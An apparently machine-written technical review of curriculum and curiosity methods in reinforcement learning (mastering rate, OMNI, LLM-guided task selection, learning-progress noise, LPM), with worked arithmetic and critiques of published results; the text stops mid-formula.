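Willems, Lahlou and Bengio (2020), in *Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning*, describe two ways in which a teacher based on learning progress wastes practice. They trained an agent on three tasks in a simple grid world: opening a locked door, picking up a box behind a locked door, and picking up a box behind a locked door that is blocked by a ball. The teacher was their own improved version of Matiisen and colleagues' Window algorithm.

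After the first few thousand steps, the agent still scored zero on the easiest task. With no progress to compare, the teacher spent 66% of the practice on the two harder tasks, which the agent couldn't learn yet. By about step 500,000 the agent had learned the first two tasks, but the teacher still spent 90% of the practice on them because their scores kept changing slightly. Both figures come from a single training run.

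Willems and colleagues wanted the teacher to set tasks that are learnable but not yet learned. For this, a person has to supply a graph, with an arrow from each task to the tasks it prepares the student for, and rough lower and upper bounds on the average reward for each task. The *mastering rate* of a task c is

M(c) = (r − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

where r is the student's average reward over its last ten attempts. The values r_min and r_max start at the person's bounds and move outwards whenever r goes beyond them. A mastering rate near 1 means that the student has learned the task. The teacher then gives each task a weight:

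weight(c) = M_before(c)^p × [δ(1 − M(c)) + (1 − δ)|β(c)|] × [1 − M_after(c)]

M_before is the lowest mastering rate among the tasks that lead to c, or 1 if there are none. M_after is the lowest among the tasks that come immediately after c, or 0 if there are none. β is the slope of the student's recent scores on c, divided by the steepest slope on any task. In the experiments, p was 6 and δ was 0.6.

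The first factor holds back tasks whose prerequisites the student hasn't mastered. It is the mastering rate of the weakest prerequisite raised to the sixth power, so a rate of 0.5 gives about 0.02 and a rate of 0.9 gives 0.53. The middle factor favours tasks that the student hasn't mastered, and includes some learning progress in case the upper bound was too low. The last factor drops a task once the student has mastered the tasks that follow it. Each task then passes 20% of its weight back to its immediate prerequisites, and after that 5% on to the tasks that follow.

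The mastering rate led to much higher rewards than the learning-progress teacher in two series of six tasks, with ten runs per method. In the first series, the agent had to find a key and fetch a ball from a locked room, with more and larger rooms in each successive task. With the learning-progress teacher, the median reward on the three hardest tasks was near zero after 10 million steps. With the mastering rate, even the lower quartile on those tasks was above 0.8 after 6 million steps. In the second series, the agent with the learning-progress teacher never earned a positive reward on any task, while the upper quartile with the mastering rate passed 0.7 on five of the six tasks. The mastering rate also reduced the number of examples a network needed to learn nine-digit addition.

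It is hard to say how much of this result came from the formula. The mastering-rate teacher was given the order of the tasks, while the algorithm it was compared with was not, and Willems and colleagues did not test a simple hand-made curriculum that followed the same order. They consider the need for a graph a minor drawback because the tasks in earlier studies already had a natural order, such as the size of a maze.

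The upper bounds can be rough as long as they are too low rather than too high. Willems and colleagues set every upper bound to 0.5 when the true maximum was about 0.9, and the method still worked. But suppose the designer assumed a maximum of 1 for Kanitscheider and colleagues' jungle planks, which a perfect agent can collect in only 20% of episodes. The mastering rate for that task would never rise above 0.2, and any task that depended on it would have its weight multiplied by at most 0.2⁶, or about 0.00006.

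A lucky streak can keep an unlearnable task in the curriculum even when the bound is right. Suppose the designer knows that nobody can win more than half of all coin flips, and sets the bound for task C to 0.5. A run of ten wins, which takes about 2,000 flips on average, raises r_max to 1. After that, task C has an average mastering rate of 0.5 and keeps a weight of about 0.3 or more, however long the student practises. The graph makes the teacher wait before setting E, but doesn't make the teacher give up on C.

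### A language model's opinion of what is interesting

A person can't draw a graph of endless tasks. Zhang and colleagues therefore turned to language models, which have read a great deal of what people write about the things they find interesting or boring. OMNI, short for "Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness", keeps a learning-progress teacher and filters its choices:

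1. The teacher measures the student's learning progress on every task and gives each task a weight, which is higher where progress is higher.
2. It takes the task with the highest success rate and labels it interesting.
3. It asks a language model which of the remaining tasks would be boring for a student that can already do the interesting ones.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with the tasks that have no label yet, until every task has one.
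5. It multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001.

For example, if the student is best at collecting wood, the language model marks the tasks from "collect 2 wood" to "collect 10 wood" as boring. The next interesting task might be to place a table.

The main experiment used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Zhang and colleagues chose 15 tasks as interesting and added 90 numerical variations of them as boring tasks. They also added 1,023 tasks on which the student always failed. If progress were equal on the first two groups, choosing tasks by learning progress alone would give the interesting ones 14% of the practice, and adding a perfect filter for interesting tasks would give them over 99%.

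They ran two further tests, in BabyAI and AI2-THOR. BabyAI is a grid world with 1,364 tasks, each a sequence of up to five instructions such as going to an object or opening a door. AI2-THOR is a realistic simulated kitchen with infinitely many possible tasks, so the language model also invented the tasks and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. The table gives medians over ten runs. A task counted as learned at a success rate of 20% in the first two environments and 60% in the kitchen.

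| Measure | Random choice | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter: interesting tasks learned | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter: all tasks learned | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter: average success, interesting tasks | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Crafter: average success, interesting and boring tasks | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| BabyAI: tasks learned | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR: tasks learned | 0 | 2 | 13 |

OMNI's students did better even when the boring tasks counted towards the score. Practising the variations was therefore an inefficient way to learn them, presumably because a student that can reliably find wood needs little extra training to collect nine pieces of it. This strengthens the case against relying on learning progress alone, since OMNI's advantage doesn't depend on agreeing with Zhang and colleagues about which tasks are interesting.

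The results are weaker evidence on whether language models can judge for themselves which tasks are interesting. In Crafter, GPT-3's instructions included examples that marked repeats of a task the student could already do as uninteresting, so the model had to apply a rule that people had shown it. GPT-4's instructions for BabyAI likewise included examples that rejected recombinations of familiar tasks. The kitchen instructions had no examples, but there the learning-progress teacher had to choose among randomly generated tasks that were mostly too hard, so OMNI's advantage may come mainly from inventing easier tasks.

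Zhang and colleagues also compared the language model with other filters. A hand-made list of interesting tasks did about as well as the language model in both Crafter and BabyAI. In Crafter, a program that grouped tasks by the similarity of their descriptions also did about as well when the boring tasks were only numerical variations, but significantly worse when they included combinations such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe". The description of a combined task looks different from the description of either part, even if the student can already do both parts.

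*OMNI-EPIC*, a 2024 successor, applies the idea to environments that are themselves written in code. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of reinforcement learning with multiple levels of skill, calls language models a promising way to decide which goals are interesting, but lists a general measure of interest and difficulty as an open question.

### Subtracting the success of random play

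OMNI's learning-progress teacher is the Minecraft teacher of Kanitscheider and colleagues with one correction, which Zhang and colleagues tested separately. To favour changes at low success rates, it passes both its fast and its slow average of the success rate through the function

f(p) = 0.9p / (0.1 + 0.8p)

and takes the difference between the results. If the slow average is 0 and the fast one is 0.05, the progress counts as 0.32. If they are 0.50 and 0.55, it counts as only 0.02.

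This puts some easy tasks at a disadvantage. An untrained agent may complete a task half the time by accident, and the teacher then treats the task as though the student had already learned much of it. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure how often an agent that acts at random succeeds, and replace each success rate with

normalised success = (success − random success) / (1 − random success)

When a random policy succeeds half the time, normalizing against that baseline turns success rates of 0.50 and 0.55 into 0 and 0.1. The same improvement then counts as 0.5 instead of 0.02.

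To test the correction, Zhang and colleagues trained students in Crafter for 30 million steps with and without it, using ten seeds for each. The students with the correction had a higher average success rate and learned more tasks. The differences were statistically significant halfway through training, three quarters of the way through and at the end.

The correction removes the success that an agent gets without any skill, but it leaves other effects of chance. For the coin flip, the normalised success rate is zero on average, as it should be. But the teacher estimates success from a limited number of episodes, and a lucky streak can raise the fast average to 0.55 while the slow one stays at 0.50. That streak now counts as learning progress of 0.5, about 30 times as much as before the correction. The correction also doesn't help with the jungle planks, because an agent acting at random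 would rarely collect any, so there is almost nothing to subtract. None of the Crafter tasks in this test were decided purely by chance, so the improvement doesn't show how the correction would handle a coin flip.

Zhang and colleagues also ran one test in which luck mattered more. Their main experiments left out Crafter's monsters and the need to find food, partly because bad luck with either could stop an agent from completing an unrelated task. When they restored both, OMNI still did better than learning progress alone, and learning progress still did better than random choice. They ran each method only three times in this test.

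### Predicting what practice will lead to

OMNI judges each task by what the student can already do. It doesn't ask which other tasks the practice would help with. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, start from that question. They split the expected value of practising a task m into three parts:

value of m = w(m) × gain on m + Σ w(m′) × gain on m′ + later gains

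Here w is the importance of a task to the final goal, and the sum covers the immediate gains on all other tasks. The later gains come from future practice, which may be more productive because of what the student learned from m. The result is close to the useful difficulty defined at the start, written so that each part can be estimated.

Learning progress estimates only the gain on m, the task being practiced. Pappalardo and colleagues show that this is enough if all tasks are equally important, practicing one has no immediate effect on the others, and practice doesn't change how well the student learns later. The last two conditions exclude most of the reasons for having a curriculum.

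The method keeps ALP and adds two estimates from a language model, Gemini 3.7 Flash. The model produces all its estimates before training starts, using descriptions of the game, the tasks and the student.

*Downstream potential* estimates how much other tasks would benefit. For every pair of tasks, the model says whether learning the first would help the student do or learn the second. It answers five times, and the share of positive answers becomes the strength of the link. The potential of a task m is

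D(m) = Σ w(t) × (strength of the best path from m to t)

where t covers the other tasks that the student hasn't yet solved. A path can have one or two links, and its strength is the product of the links' strengths, multiplied by 0.3 for each link. If the model always links m to a target of importance 1, m gets a potential of 0.3. If the only path runs through another task and both links have full strength, m gets 0.09. The teacher multiplies a measure of the student's progress on m by the sum of the task's own importance and its potential, after adjusting the two to comparable scales.

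*Feasibility* estimates whether the student is ready for a task on which it rarely succeeds. The model either classifies the task as one a beginner could learn directly or lists one to three prerequisite tasks. In the second case, the estimate rises with the student's success on the prerequisites. In the five-task example, the model might list B as a prerequisite for E. The feasibility of E would then be 0.3 in the second period, even though the student had never succeeded at it. Learning progress can't distinguish E from D in this way.

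But feasibility wouldn't necessarily separate them either. The model can't label a task impossible, so it would have to name some preparation for D as well. Once the student had mastered that preparation, D would look ready to learn from then on. Feasibility assigns only 10% of the practice, which limits the damage. Another 10% goes to random tasks, and the remaining 80% depends on progress.

#### Large gains for single targets

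Pappalardo and colleagues tested the method on 256 goals in Craftax, a more elaborate relative of Crafter with nine levels to explore. In the first set of experiments, one goal was the target and the other 255 were available for practice. The table gives the success rate on three targets after 1.5 billion steps, averaged over five runs.

| Target | ALP alone | With both estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the dungeon | 2% | 44% |
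| Have 64 pieces of wood | 0% | 17% |
| Place a furnace | 0% | 79% |

On a fourth target, defeating a skeleton, both methods ended with similar success rates, but the student with the extra estimates reached 50% success sooner in every pair of runs. Students that practised only the target ended with zero success on all four targets.

Most of the benefit came from downstream potential. Without it, no method succeeded at all on the wood or furnace targets by the end of training. In the best run on the wood target, the teacher first set goals that required less wood, then moved to the target as the student became reliable at those goals. Feasibility made some improvements happen earlier but delayed progress on the furnace.

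The comparison somewhat favors the new method. When only the target has any importance, the ALP teacher multiplies progress on every other goal by zero, so it can't use that progress to choose what to practice. Pappalardo and colleagues checked this by giving half the importance to the other goals. The ALP student then learned to defeat skeletons faster, though still more slowly than the student trained with the new method. It did worse on the dungeon and still failed with the wood and the furnace.

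The choice of targets also matters. Pappalardo and colleagues ran each candidate once and kept only those on which at least one method succeeded, which excluded two. Results also varied widely between runs. For the dungeon, the average was 44% with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points, and tripling the weight on downstream potential reduced the average to 25%.

#### Smaller and uneven gains across all the goals

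When all 256 goals mattered equally, the extra estimates helped less. A student that could use only the game's basic actions learned slightly faster early on with them, but ended up at about the same level as with ALP alone. About 94% of the goals that either method achieved were also achieved by the other.

The advantage lasted with a different kind of student, which could run the behaviour it had learned for another goal for 32 steps at a time. With both estimates, this student's average success rate was 31.3%, against 25.5% with ALP alone, and it had at least some success on 41.3% of the goals, against 31.6%. Knowing which skills lead to others is more useful to a student that can reuse its skills directly.

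Both kinds of student also learned more with plain ALP than with random choice or with a teacher that used Florensa and colleagues' 10% to 90% band. Learning progress therefore gives a teacher much of what it needs when the goal is broad competence. The case for outside knowledge is strongest when one difficult task matters most.

### When the outside knowledge is wrong

Defenders of learning progress can reply that outside knowledge takes a lot of work to provide and is sometimes wrong. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that hand-made lists like the one in their comparison would take too much labour in more complex environments. Experts also misjudge learners. Portelas and colleagues found that their expert curriculum trained walkers with normal legs less well than ALP-GMM did.

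Language models make outside knowledge easier to obtain. The two sets of judgements for Craftax took about 480 queries for each kind of student, which is few compared with a billion steps of training. But someone still had to describe the game in detail, including its levels, creatures and crafting rules. Such descriptions may not exist for a new environment.

Some theorists also think that a learner's own record contains more information than current teachers use. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) argues that past progress can statistically predict future breakthroughs, and that the best predictor is how long progress has stalled. The argument concerns a learner that looks for patterns to compress data, so it isn't direct evidence about practice tasks. Even if it applied to them, a student's improvement at a task such as arranging silverware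 could be predictable without being useful.

Zhang and colleagues saw the effect of a mistaken judgement by GPT-3 when they gave Crafter tasks several names. "Gather wood" and "collect wood" had the same condition for success, and GPT-3 marked one as boring once the student could do the other. But the student started with no English and had to learn each word separately. The table compares the results after 30 million steps on the original tasks, their numerical variations and all the synonyms.

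| Teacher | Tasks learned | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress alone | 302 | 0.32 |
| OMNI | 307 | 0.31 |
| OMNI, told that the student doesn't know synonyms | 393 | 0.43 |
| Hand-made list | 389 | 0.42 |

The mistake removed OMNI's advantage over learning progress alone across the full set, but didn't make it clearly worse. OMNI still did better on the 90 tasks that the hand-made list counted as interesting. Adding the missing fact to the instructions solved the problem, but Zhang and colleagues knew to look for it because the hand-made list had done so much better. Without such a list, the error would have been harder to notice. Zhang and colleagues also showed GPT-3 and GPT-4 the student's different success rates on synonymous tasks, and both models changed their judgements accordingly. They describe this result as preliminary and didn't train a student with the revised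 judgements.

Errors could become more serious if a system learned to invent tasks that the language model would label as interesting. Zhang and colleagues expect any model of what is interesting to develop faults once another system optimises against it, and suggest correcting it with regular human feedback.

Pappalardo and colleagues tested a more drastic error by randomly swapping the goals' names in the graph of downstream links. The scrambled graphs kept some of the benefit, but in the successful runs for the dungeon and the furnace, they still happened to give high potential to goals the student needed, such as approaching a ladder or obtaining a wooden pickaxe. The result therefore may not show that the method tolerates bad advice.

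## Whether measured progress can be told from chance

OMNI and the teacher from Pappalardo and colleagues both measure learning progress, then adjust it with outside knowledge, so errors in the measurement carry over into the choice of tasks. True progress on a coin flip is zero, but a teacher has to estimate the success rate from wins and losses, which vary between attempts even when the student and the task stay the same.

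The figures in the next three subsections are arithmetic on the five-task example, not published findings.

### Comparing single attempts

Suppose the teacher compares one old attempt at a task with one new one, scoring each as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and calculates ALP = |new score − old score|. The ALP is 1 if the two results differ and 0 if they match. They differ when the student fails and later succeeds, or succeeds and later fails. If the attempts are independent, the expected value is

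E[ALP] = p_new(1 − p_old) + p_old(1 − p_new)

where p_old and p_new are the success rates at the two times.

| Task | True progress | Expected single-attempt ALP |
|---|---|---|
| A (mastered) | 0 | 0 |
| B (improving) | 0.1 | 0.38 |
| C (coin flip) | 0 | 0.50 |
| D (impossible) | 0 | 0 |
| E (out of reach for now) | 0 | 0 |

This teacher correctly ignores A and D, but it ranks the coin flip above B. Even B's score comes almost entirely from luck, since it would have been 0.375 if B's success rate had stayed at 0.25 throughout.

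When a success rate stays at p, the formula becomes 2p(1 − p), twice the variance of the outcome, so the teacher is in effect applying the intermediate-difficulty rule.

More comparisons of this kind don't help. The absolute difference between two coin flips is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the average over a thousand pairs will be close to 0.50. Signed differences would average out to zero because chance gains and losses cancel, but the teacher takes the absolute value of each difference before averaging.

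ALP-GMM compares single rewards in this way and averages the results within each cluster of tasks. This did little harm with the simulated walkers, because an impossible track gave almost the same reward each time. On a track where a random event decided whether the walker earned 0 or 200, the average ALP would stay at 100 however long the walker practised.

### Averaging before comparing

A better method is to average n old attempts, average n new ones, and only then take the absolute difference. GRIMGEP does this with the older and newer halves of its record. The difference between the two averages is roughly normally distributed, with mean δ = p_new − p_old and variance

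s² = [p_new(1 − p_new) + p_old(1 − p_old)] / n

so its expected absolute value is about

s√(2/π) · exp(−δ²/2s²) + δ[2Φ(δ/s) − 1]

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For the coin, δ is zero and the formula reduces to 0.56/√n.

| Attempts in each average | Coin flip | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (exact) | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
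| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

B's expected score overtakes the coin's at about 13 attempts per average. The coin's expected score keeps falling after that but never reaches zero, and halving it takes four times as many attempts. Individual scores vary, so even with 100 attempts in each average, the coin still scores higher than B in about a quarter of comparisons.

The teacher could also estimate the effect of chance and subtract it. The expected square of the difference is δ² + s², and the teacher can estimate s² from the results. After the subtraction, the coin scores zero on average and B scores 0.01. But when n is 100, the coin's corrected score still has a standard deviation of about 0.007, so chance can easily bring it level with B.

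Averaging also causes delay. With 100 attempts in each average, a task needs 200 attempts before its first comparison, and a student that could master it in 50 would have finished long before then. When B stops improving, its score stays positive for up to 200 more attempts, because the older average still includes results from before the plateau. For the 25,000 goals in Gaven and colleagues' text game, one comparison for each goal would take five million episodes, ten times their agent's total.

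Short averages are even less useful than the table suggests, because the true rates in the table always differ by 0.1. If B improves by 0.001 per attempt, the true success rates behind two consecutive averages of ten attempts differ by only 0.01. Pooling results from similar tasks, as MAGELLAN does, gives larger samples without requiring more attempts at each task. But the tasks must be similar, or a change in the mix of tasks may look like progress.

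### Choosing the largest of many estimates

A teacher with many tasks usually favours those with the highest scores, and the more tasks there are, the more likely it is that one scores highly by chance. Suppose the teacher has 100 coin-flip tasks alongside B and uses 100 attempts in each average. A typical coin scores about 0.06, but the highest of the 100 will score about 0.19 on average, nearly twice as much as B. The teacher would need about 380 attempts per average to bring the highest coin's score down to B's level.

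When a coin's high score is only luck, the score tends to fall soon after the student starts practising it, because practice produces new results. By then another coin is likely to have the highest score, so the student can spend a long time moving from coin to coin.

Giving each task practice in proportion to its score doesn't solve the problem. The 100 coins have a combined expected score of about 5.6, so B would get less than 2% of the practice. The amount of averaging a teacher needs therefore depends on the number of unlearnable tasks available, which is usually unknown.

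### When scores change without new learning

All this assumes that the success rate on an unlearnable task stays the same. If the rate changes, more data will only confirm the change. Suppose a student's success rate rises from 0.3 to 0.6 only because its opponent is gradually getting weaker. A teacher that uses only scores will record the rise as real progress.

The number of participants can have the same effect. In *Learning Progress Driven Multi-Agent Curriculum*, Zhao, Li and Pajarinen (2022) trained teams of simulated agents with a teacher that chose the team size. In one task, the agents had to cover eight landmarks and earned a reward only while they covered at least four. A larger team covers more landmarks even if everyone moves at random. One comparison method, which drew team sizes at random with an average of about 11 agents, got the highest rewards during training but no better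 results on the target task, which had eight agents. If a teacher compared an early score from a small team with a later one from a large team, it would count the effect of the extra agents as learning progress. To avoid this, it should compare only teams of the same size, much as IAC compares errors only within groups of similar situations.

Zhao and colleagues' own measure of "learning progress" has a different weakness, because it doesn't compare two times at all. They define it as

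LP = ½ E[(R − V)²]

where R is the total reward that the team goes on to receive and V is the value network's prediction of it. They reason that the predictions settle down once the policy stops changing, so a large error suggests that the agents are still learning. But this is a prediction error, and part of it is irreducible when rewards depend on chance. For the coin flip it would stay at 0.125 forever, compared with 0.105 for B at its second-period success rate.

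In all three of Zhao and colleagues' tests, including a ten-player matching game and a StarCraft battle, learning was still faster with this method than with a similar teacher that favoured high rewards. The method has some protection against noise, because the teacher stops using the measure and moves towards the target task once the average expected reward passes a threshold. None of the tests included a task decided purely by chance.

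#### Forgetting and relearning

Forgetting can also create false progress. Suppose that practising either of two skills raises its success rate from 0.6 to 0.8 but lowers the other's from 0.8 to 0.6. In each cycle of practising both, each skill loses 0.2 and regains it, for a total ALP of 0.4 per skill. The student ends every cycle where it began, but the teacher still measures progress on both tasks.

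Absolute learning progress (ALP) gives the same credit for recovering an old skill as for gaining a new one. Ignoring losses wouldn't solve this, because each recovery would still count as a gain. The teacher could count only scores above the student's previous best, but then nothing would lead it back to a forgotten task, and a lucky streak on a random task could still count as progress. Relearning can also be useful, since the aim is good performance at the end of training. In Kanitscheider and colleagues' Minecraft experiments, the measure that counted losses prevented repeated collapses in performance.

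#### Old behaviour on new tasks

ALP-GMM compares each reward with the one from the most similar earlier task, which the learner may have attempted long ago. In the earlier example, a walker's reward rose from 40 to 190 between two similar tracks attempted far apart in time. The walker may have learned everything it needed on other tracks in between. The ALP of 150 shows that the walker has improved, but not that practice on these tracks caused the improvement or would lead to more.

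Scheler, Niehues and Klink (2023), in *Self-Paced Absolute Learning Progress as a Regularized Approach to Curriculum Learning*, make this criticism of ALP-GMM. They argue that an improvement from a very low reward to a fairly low one often comes from behaviour the student has already learned, while an improvement from a high reward to a higher one is more likely to involve something new. Their method, SPALP, first rescales all rewards to run from −1 to 0. It then calculates ALP from transformed rewards:

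f(x) = −α(1 − exp(x/α))

This function shrinks differences between low rewards more than differences between high ones. With α = 0.5, an increase from −0.9 to −0.8 counts as 0.018, while one from −0.2 to −0.1 counts as 0.074. The teacher adjusts α during training and turns the transformation off once the average reward is high enough.

Scheler and colleagues compared SPALP with ALP-GMM in three environments. In an artificial one, where formulas determined the student's progress, SPALP mastered more tasks in all eight versions. But each SPALP result came from three runs and used the best of several settings for that version. With simulated walkers, SPALP reached about the same level as ALP-GMM sooner, but this comparison used three runs of SPALP and ten of ALP-GMM. On a ball-catching task, the two performed similarly. Scheler and colleagues say that SPALP clearly beat ALP-GMM only in the artificial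 environment.

The criticism is stronger than the remedy. SPALP uses the size of the reward to estimate whether a behaviour is new, an approach opposite to Kanitscheider and colleagues' choice to give more weight to improvements at low success rates. It also doesn't help with coin flips. If every reward is either −1 or 0, the function shrinks every difference by the same factor, so the coin still ranks above B.

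### Testing many signals on the same noise

In *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward*, Linke, Ady and colleagues (2019) compared 14 intrinsic rewards in a setting simple enough to separate noise from change. The agent chooses one of several sources and receives a number from it. A separate predictor for each source estimates the source's current average. The agent tries to keep the error in these estimates low across all sources, including those it isn't currently sampling.

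One test had four sources of numbers. Two were "distractors", whose numbers varied randomly around a fixed average with a variance of 1. A third always gave the same number. The fourth was a "drifter", whose average took a small random step each time, so the predictor's estimate kept going out of date. A good agent learns the averages of the distractors and the constant source, then spends most of its time on the drifter. In a harder version, the sources switched roles after 50,000 steps and the agent wasn't told. Another test had eight sources that all drifted, at different speeds and with different amounts of noise.

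In this setting, a moving target gives the predictor something new to learn, so change is useful information, unlike changes in an opponent's strength. Rewards that require improvement are a problem here, because a predictor that follows a moving target well may never get more accurate. It has to keep learning just to maintain the same accuracy. Linke and colleagues found that such rewards could lead to less desirable behaviour when the targets moved.

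They had more success with rewards for the amount of learning, such as how far the predictor's weight moves after each observation, but only when the predictor could regulate its own learning. Each predictor uses the rule

w ← w + αδ

where w is the current estimate, δ is the latest error and α is the step size. If α is fixed, random numbers from a distractor keep pushing w back and forth, and the agent gets a reward for every push. Linke and colleagues therefore adjusted α with an existing method called Autostep, which keeps a running record of past errors. If the errors keep changing sign, the estimate is probably moving around the right answer, so Autostep reduces α. If they mostly have the same sign, the estimate is lagging behind, so α should stay high. They call a predictor that adjusts itself in this way *introspective*.

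The table shows the effect for the variances in Linke and colleagues' test. Its values are calculated, not taken from their measurements, and assume that the agent samples the source at every step.

| Step size | Average weight change, distractor | Average weight change, drifter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for both sources | 0.082 | 0.058 |
| 0.01 for the distractor, 0.5 for the drifter | 0.008 | 0.146 |

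If the distractor and the drifter had the same step size, the agent would prefer the distractor, but with suitable step sizes it would strongly prefer the drifter. In tests by Linke and colleagues, introspective predictors combined with simple rewards for the amount of learning performed best and were the most reliable and easiest to tune. The experiments had only one state and one weight per predictor. Two recent methods look for similar signals in neural networks, one by predicting errors and the other by tracking the direction of the network's changes.

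### Learning Progress Monitoring

*Learning Progress Monitoring* (LPM), the method of Hou and colleagues, gives an agent an intrinsic reward for improvements in its predictions. It uses two neural networks. The *dynamics model* predicts the next observation from the current observation and the action. The *error model* predicts how badly an earlier version of the dynamics model would have done. The method works as follows:

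1. After each action, the agent compares the new observation with the dynamics model's prediction. It calculates ε, the logarithm of the mean squared error over all the numbers in the observation.
2. It stores the observation, the action and ε in a short queue of recent experience.
3. At regular intervals, the dynamics model trains on past observations, and the error model trains on the errors in the queue. These errors come from the dynamics model as it was before the update.
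4. The intrinsic reward is the expected old error minus the actual new one:

r = g(o, a) − ε

where g(o, a) is the error model's prediction for observation o and action a.

If an update reduces the squared error in a corridor from 0.25 to 0.20, the agent gets a reward of about 0.22. In front of a television showing static, the old and new errors are about the same, so the reward is near zero even though both errors are large. Because of the logarithm, only the percentage reduction matters, so a fall from 0.0025 to 0.0020 also earns about 0.22.

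LPM avoids the bias of single-attempt ALP in two ways. It uses an average learned by the network as the old error, so one lucky or unlucky observation has less influence. Its reward can also be negative, so chance gains and losses can cancel over many training steps.

The noise in each reward depends on the observation. A colour image of 160 by 120 pixels contains 57,600 numbers. If they vary independently around the prediction, with a normal distribution, the logarithm of their average squared error has a standard deviation of only about 0.006. For a single such number, it would be about 2.2. Television static is therefore fairly easy for LPM to handle, though random photographs are harder because one picture can be much further from the prediction than another.

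#### What the theorem proves

Hou and colleagues relate the reward to *information gain*, which measures how much new data changes the model's beliefs about its own parameters θ. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the beliefs after seeing the data D from the beliefs before:

IG = KL(p(θ | D) ‖ p(θ))

The theorem assumes that the probability of the data depends on the parameters only through the mean squared error:

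log p(D | θ) = −c log MSE(θ) + constant, with c > 0

It also defines an idealised version of the reward:

r = E[log MSE(θ)] − log MSE(θ_D)

The average is over the beliefs before seeing the data, and θ_D is a parameter setting that fits the data at least as well as the average under the later beliefs. The best-fitting setting meets this condition. The theorem then states that

r ≥ IG / c

and that r is zero when the information gain is zero. The reverse also holds if different parameters give different errors.

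The proof starts from the assumption about the data, which makes c·r equal to log p(D | θ_D) minus the average of log p(D | θ) under the earlier beliefs. By the condition on θ_D, the first term is at least the average of log p(D | θ) under the later beliefs. By Jensen's inequality, the second term is at most log p(D). The difference between these two bounds is the information gain, so c·r is at least that large.

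In the abstract of the version presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Hou and colleagues call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain. In the ordinary mathematical sense, this would mean that a larger information gain always comes with a larger reward. The inequality doesn't establish this, because it sets a minimum for the reward but no maximum.

A small example satisfies all the assumptions and reverses the order. Suppose c is 1 and the model has only two possible parameter settings. In the first situation, each setting has a prior probability of 0.5, and the better setting's error is 10,000 times smaller than the other's. In the second, the better setting has a prior probability of 0.1, and its error is 100 times smaller.

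| Situation | Information gain (natural units) | Idealised reward |
|---|---|---|
| Equal prior probabilities, error ratio 10,000 | 0.69 | 4.6 |
| Prior probability of 0.1, error ratio 100 | 1.84 | 4.1 |

The second situation gives more than twice the information gain but a smaller reward. Under the theorem's assumptions, a reward of zero means that the model has learned nothing, which is the property needed to ignore a noisy TV. But the theorem doesn't show that LPM ranks learnable situations correctly.

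The idealised reward also differs from the one the agent receives. The theorem averages over possible parameter settings, while the error model averages a single network's errors over recent observations. Hou and colleagues derive the link between error and probability by assuming that noise is normally distributed with the same variance everywhere, but a television makes some places much noisier than others. They acknowledge that the method is difficult to analyse without this assumption and rely on experiments instead.

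#### Results with digits, mazes and games

The simplest experiment reused Mavor-Parker and colleagues' predictable and random pairs of handwritten digits. LPM gave similar rewards for both kinds of pair from the start, and both rewards fell to zero after about 150 training steps. Mavor-Parker and colleagues' method, which subtracts the predicted variance, took about 400 steps and gave different rewards for the two kinds until then. EDT, a recent method that rewards observations far from those already seen in the same episode, kept giving higher rewards to the random pairs. LPM's early reward for the random pairs isn't necessarily a mistake, since a model can learn what the random digits look like on average.

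Hou and colleagues then tested exploration in a 3D maze with three rooms and 2,176 places to visit. The agents had no reward except curiosity. In one noisy version, a wall in the middle room showed random pixels. In the other, standing still replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. LPM agents visited the most places in both, averaging 1,434 in the first and 1,340 in the second over ten runs.

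The final version of the paper also claims that LPM had the highest coverage "across all environments", with an average of 1,347.6 places. But in its results for the maze without noise, EDT did best, with 1,276.1. If 1,347.6 is the average of the three settings, LPM visited about 1,269 places without noise, slightly fewer than EDT, and the claim is true only of the average. LPM would also have explored more with the noisy wall than without it, which suggests that some of these differences come from variation between runs.

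A test with a simulated car in a valley shows the trade-off more clearly. The agent controlled the car's engine. In the noisy version, an extra control froze the car and replaced its position and speed with random numbers. The table shows the share of possible states each method visited, averaged over five runs. EME is another method that rewards distance from earlier observations.

| Method | Without noise | With noise |
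|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| ICM-style features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| EME | 89.2% | 32.5% |
| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Variance subtraction | 33.0% | 13.2% |

Of the seven methods, LPM was hurt least by noise and explored the most when noise was present, but it ranked fifth when there was no noise. Its lead over the disagreement method in the noisy version is also uncertain, because LPM's results had a standard deviation of 14.6 percentage points.

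The agents then played several Atari games for the games' own rewards as well as their intrinsic ones. Each game had an original version and a noisy version, in which idle actions replaced the screen with a random photograph. Hou and colleagues report that LPM did best in four of six comparisons across the two versions. In Space Invaders, noise lowered LPM's score by 3.9%, while EME, the best method there without noise, lost its entire score. In Montezuma's Revenge, LPM reached a meaningful score within 20 million steps, compared with at least 40 million for the other methods. LPM's intrinsic reward had been fading but rose sharply when the agent entered a new part of the game, so a long period without progress didn't permanently switch it off.

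### Gradient-Momentum Coupling

*Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi, 2026) measures progress by the direction of a network's changes instead of by its errors. The *gradient* for an observation indicates how each weight should change to predict that observation better. *Momentum* is a running average of recent gradients. If many observations push a weight in the same direction, its momentum grows, but random pushes mostly cancel.

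*Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (GMC) scores an observation x by how strongly its gradient acts on weights that are already changing:

r(x) = (1/√d) Σ |gᵢ · mᵢ / sᵢ|

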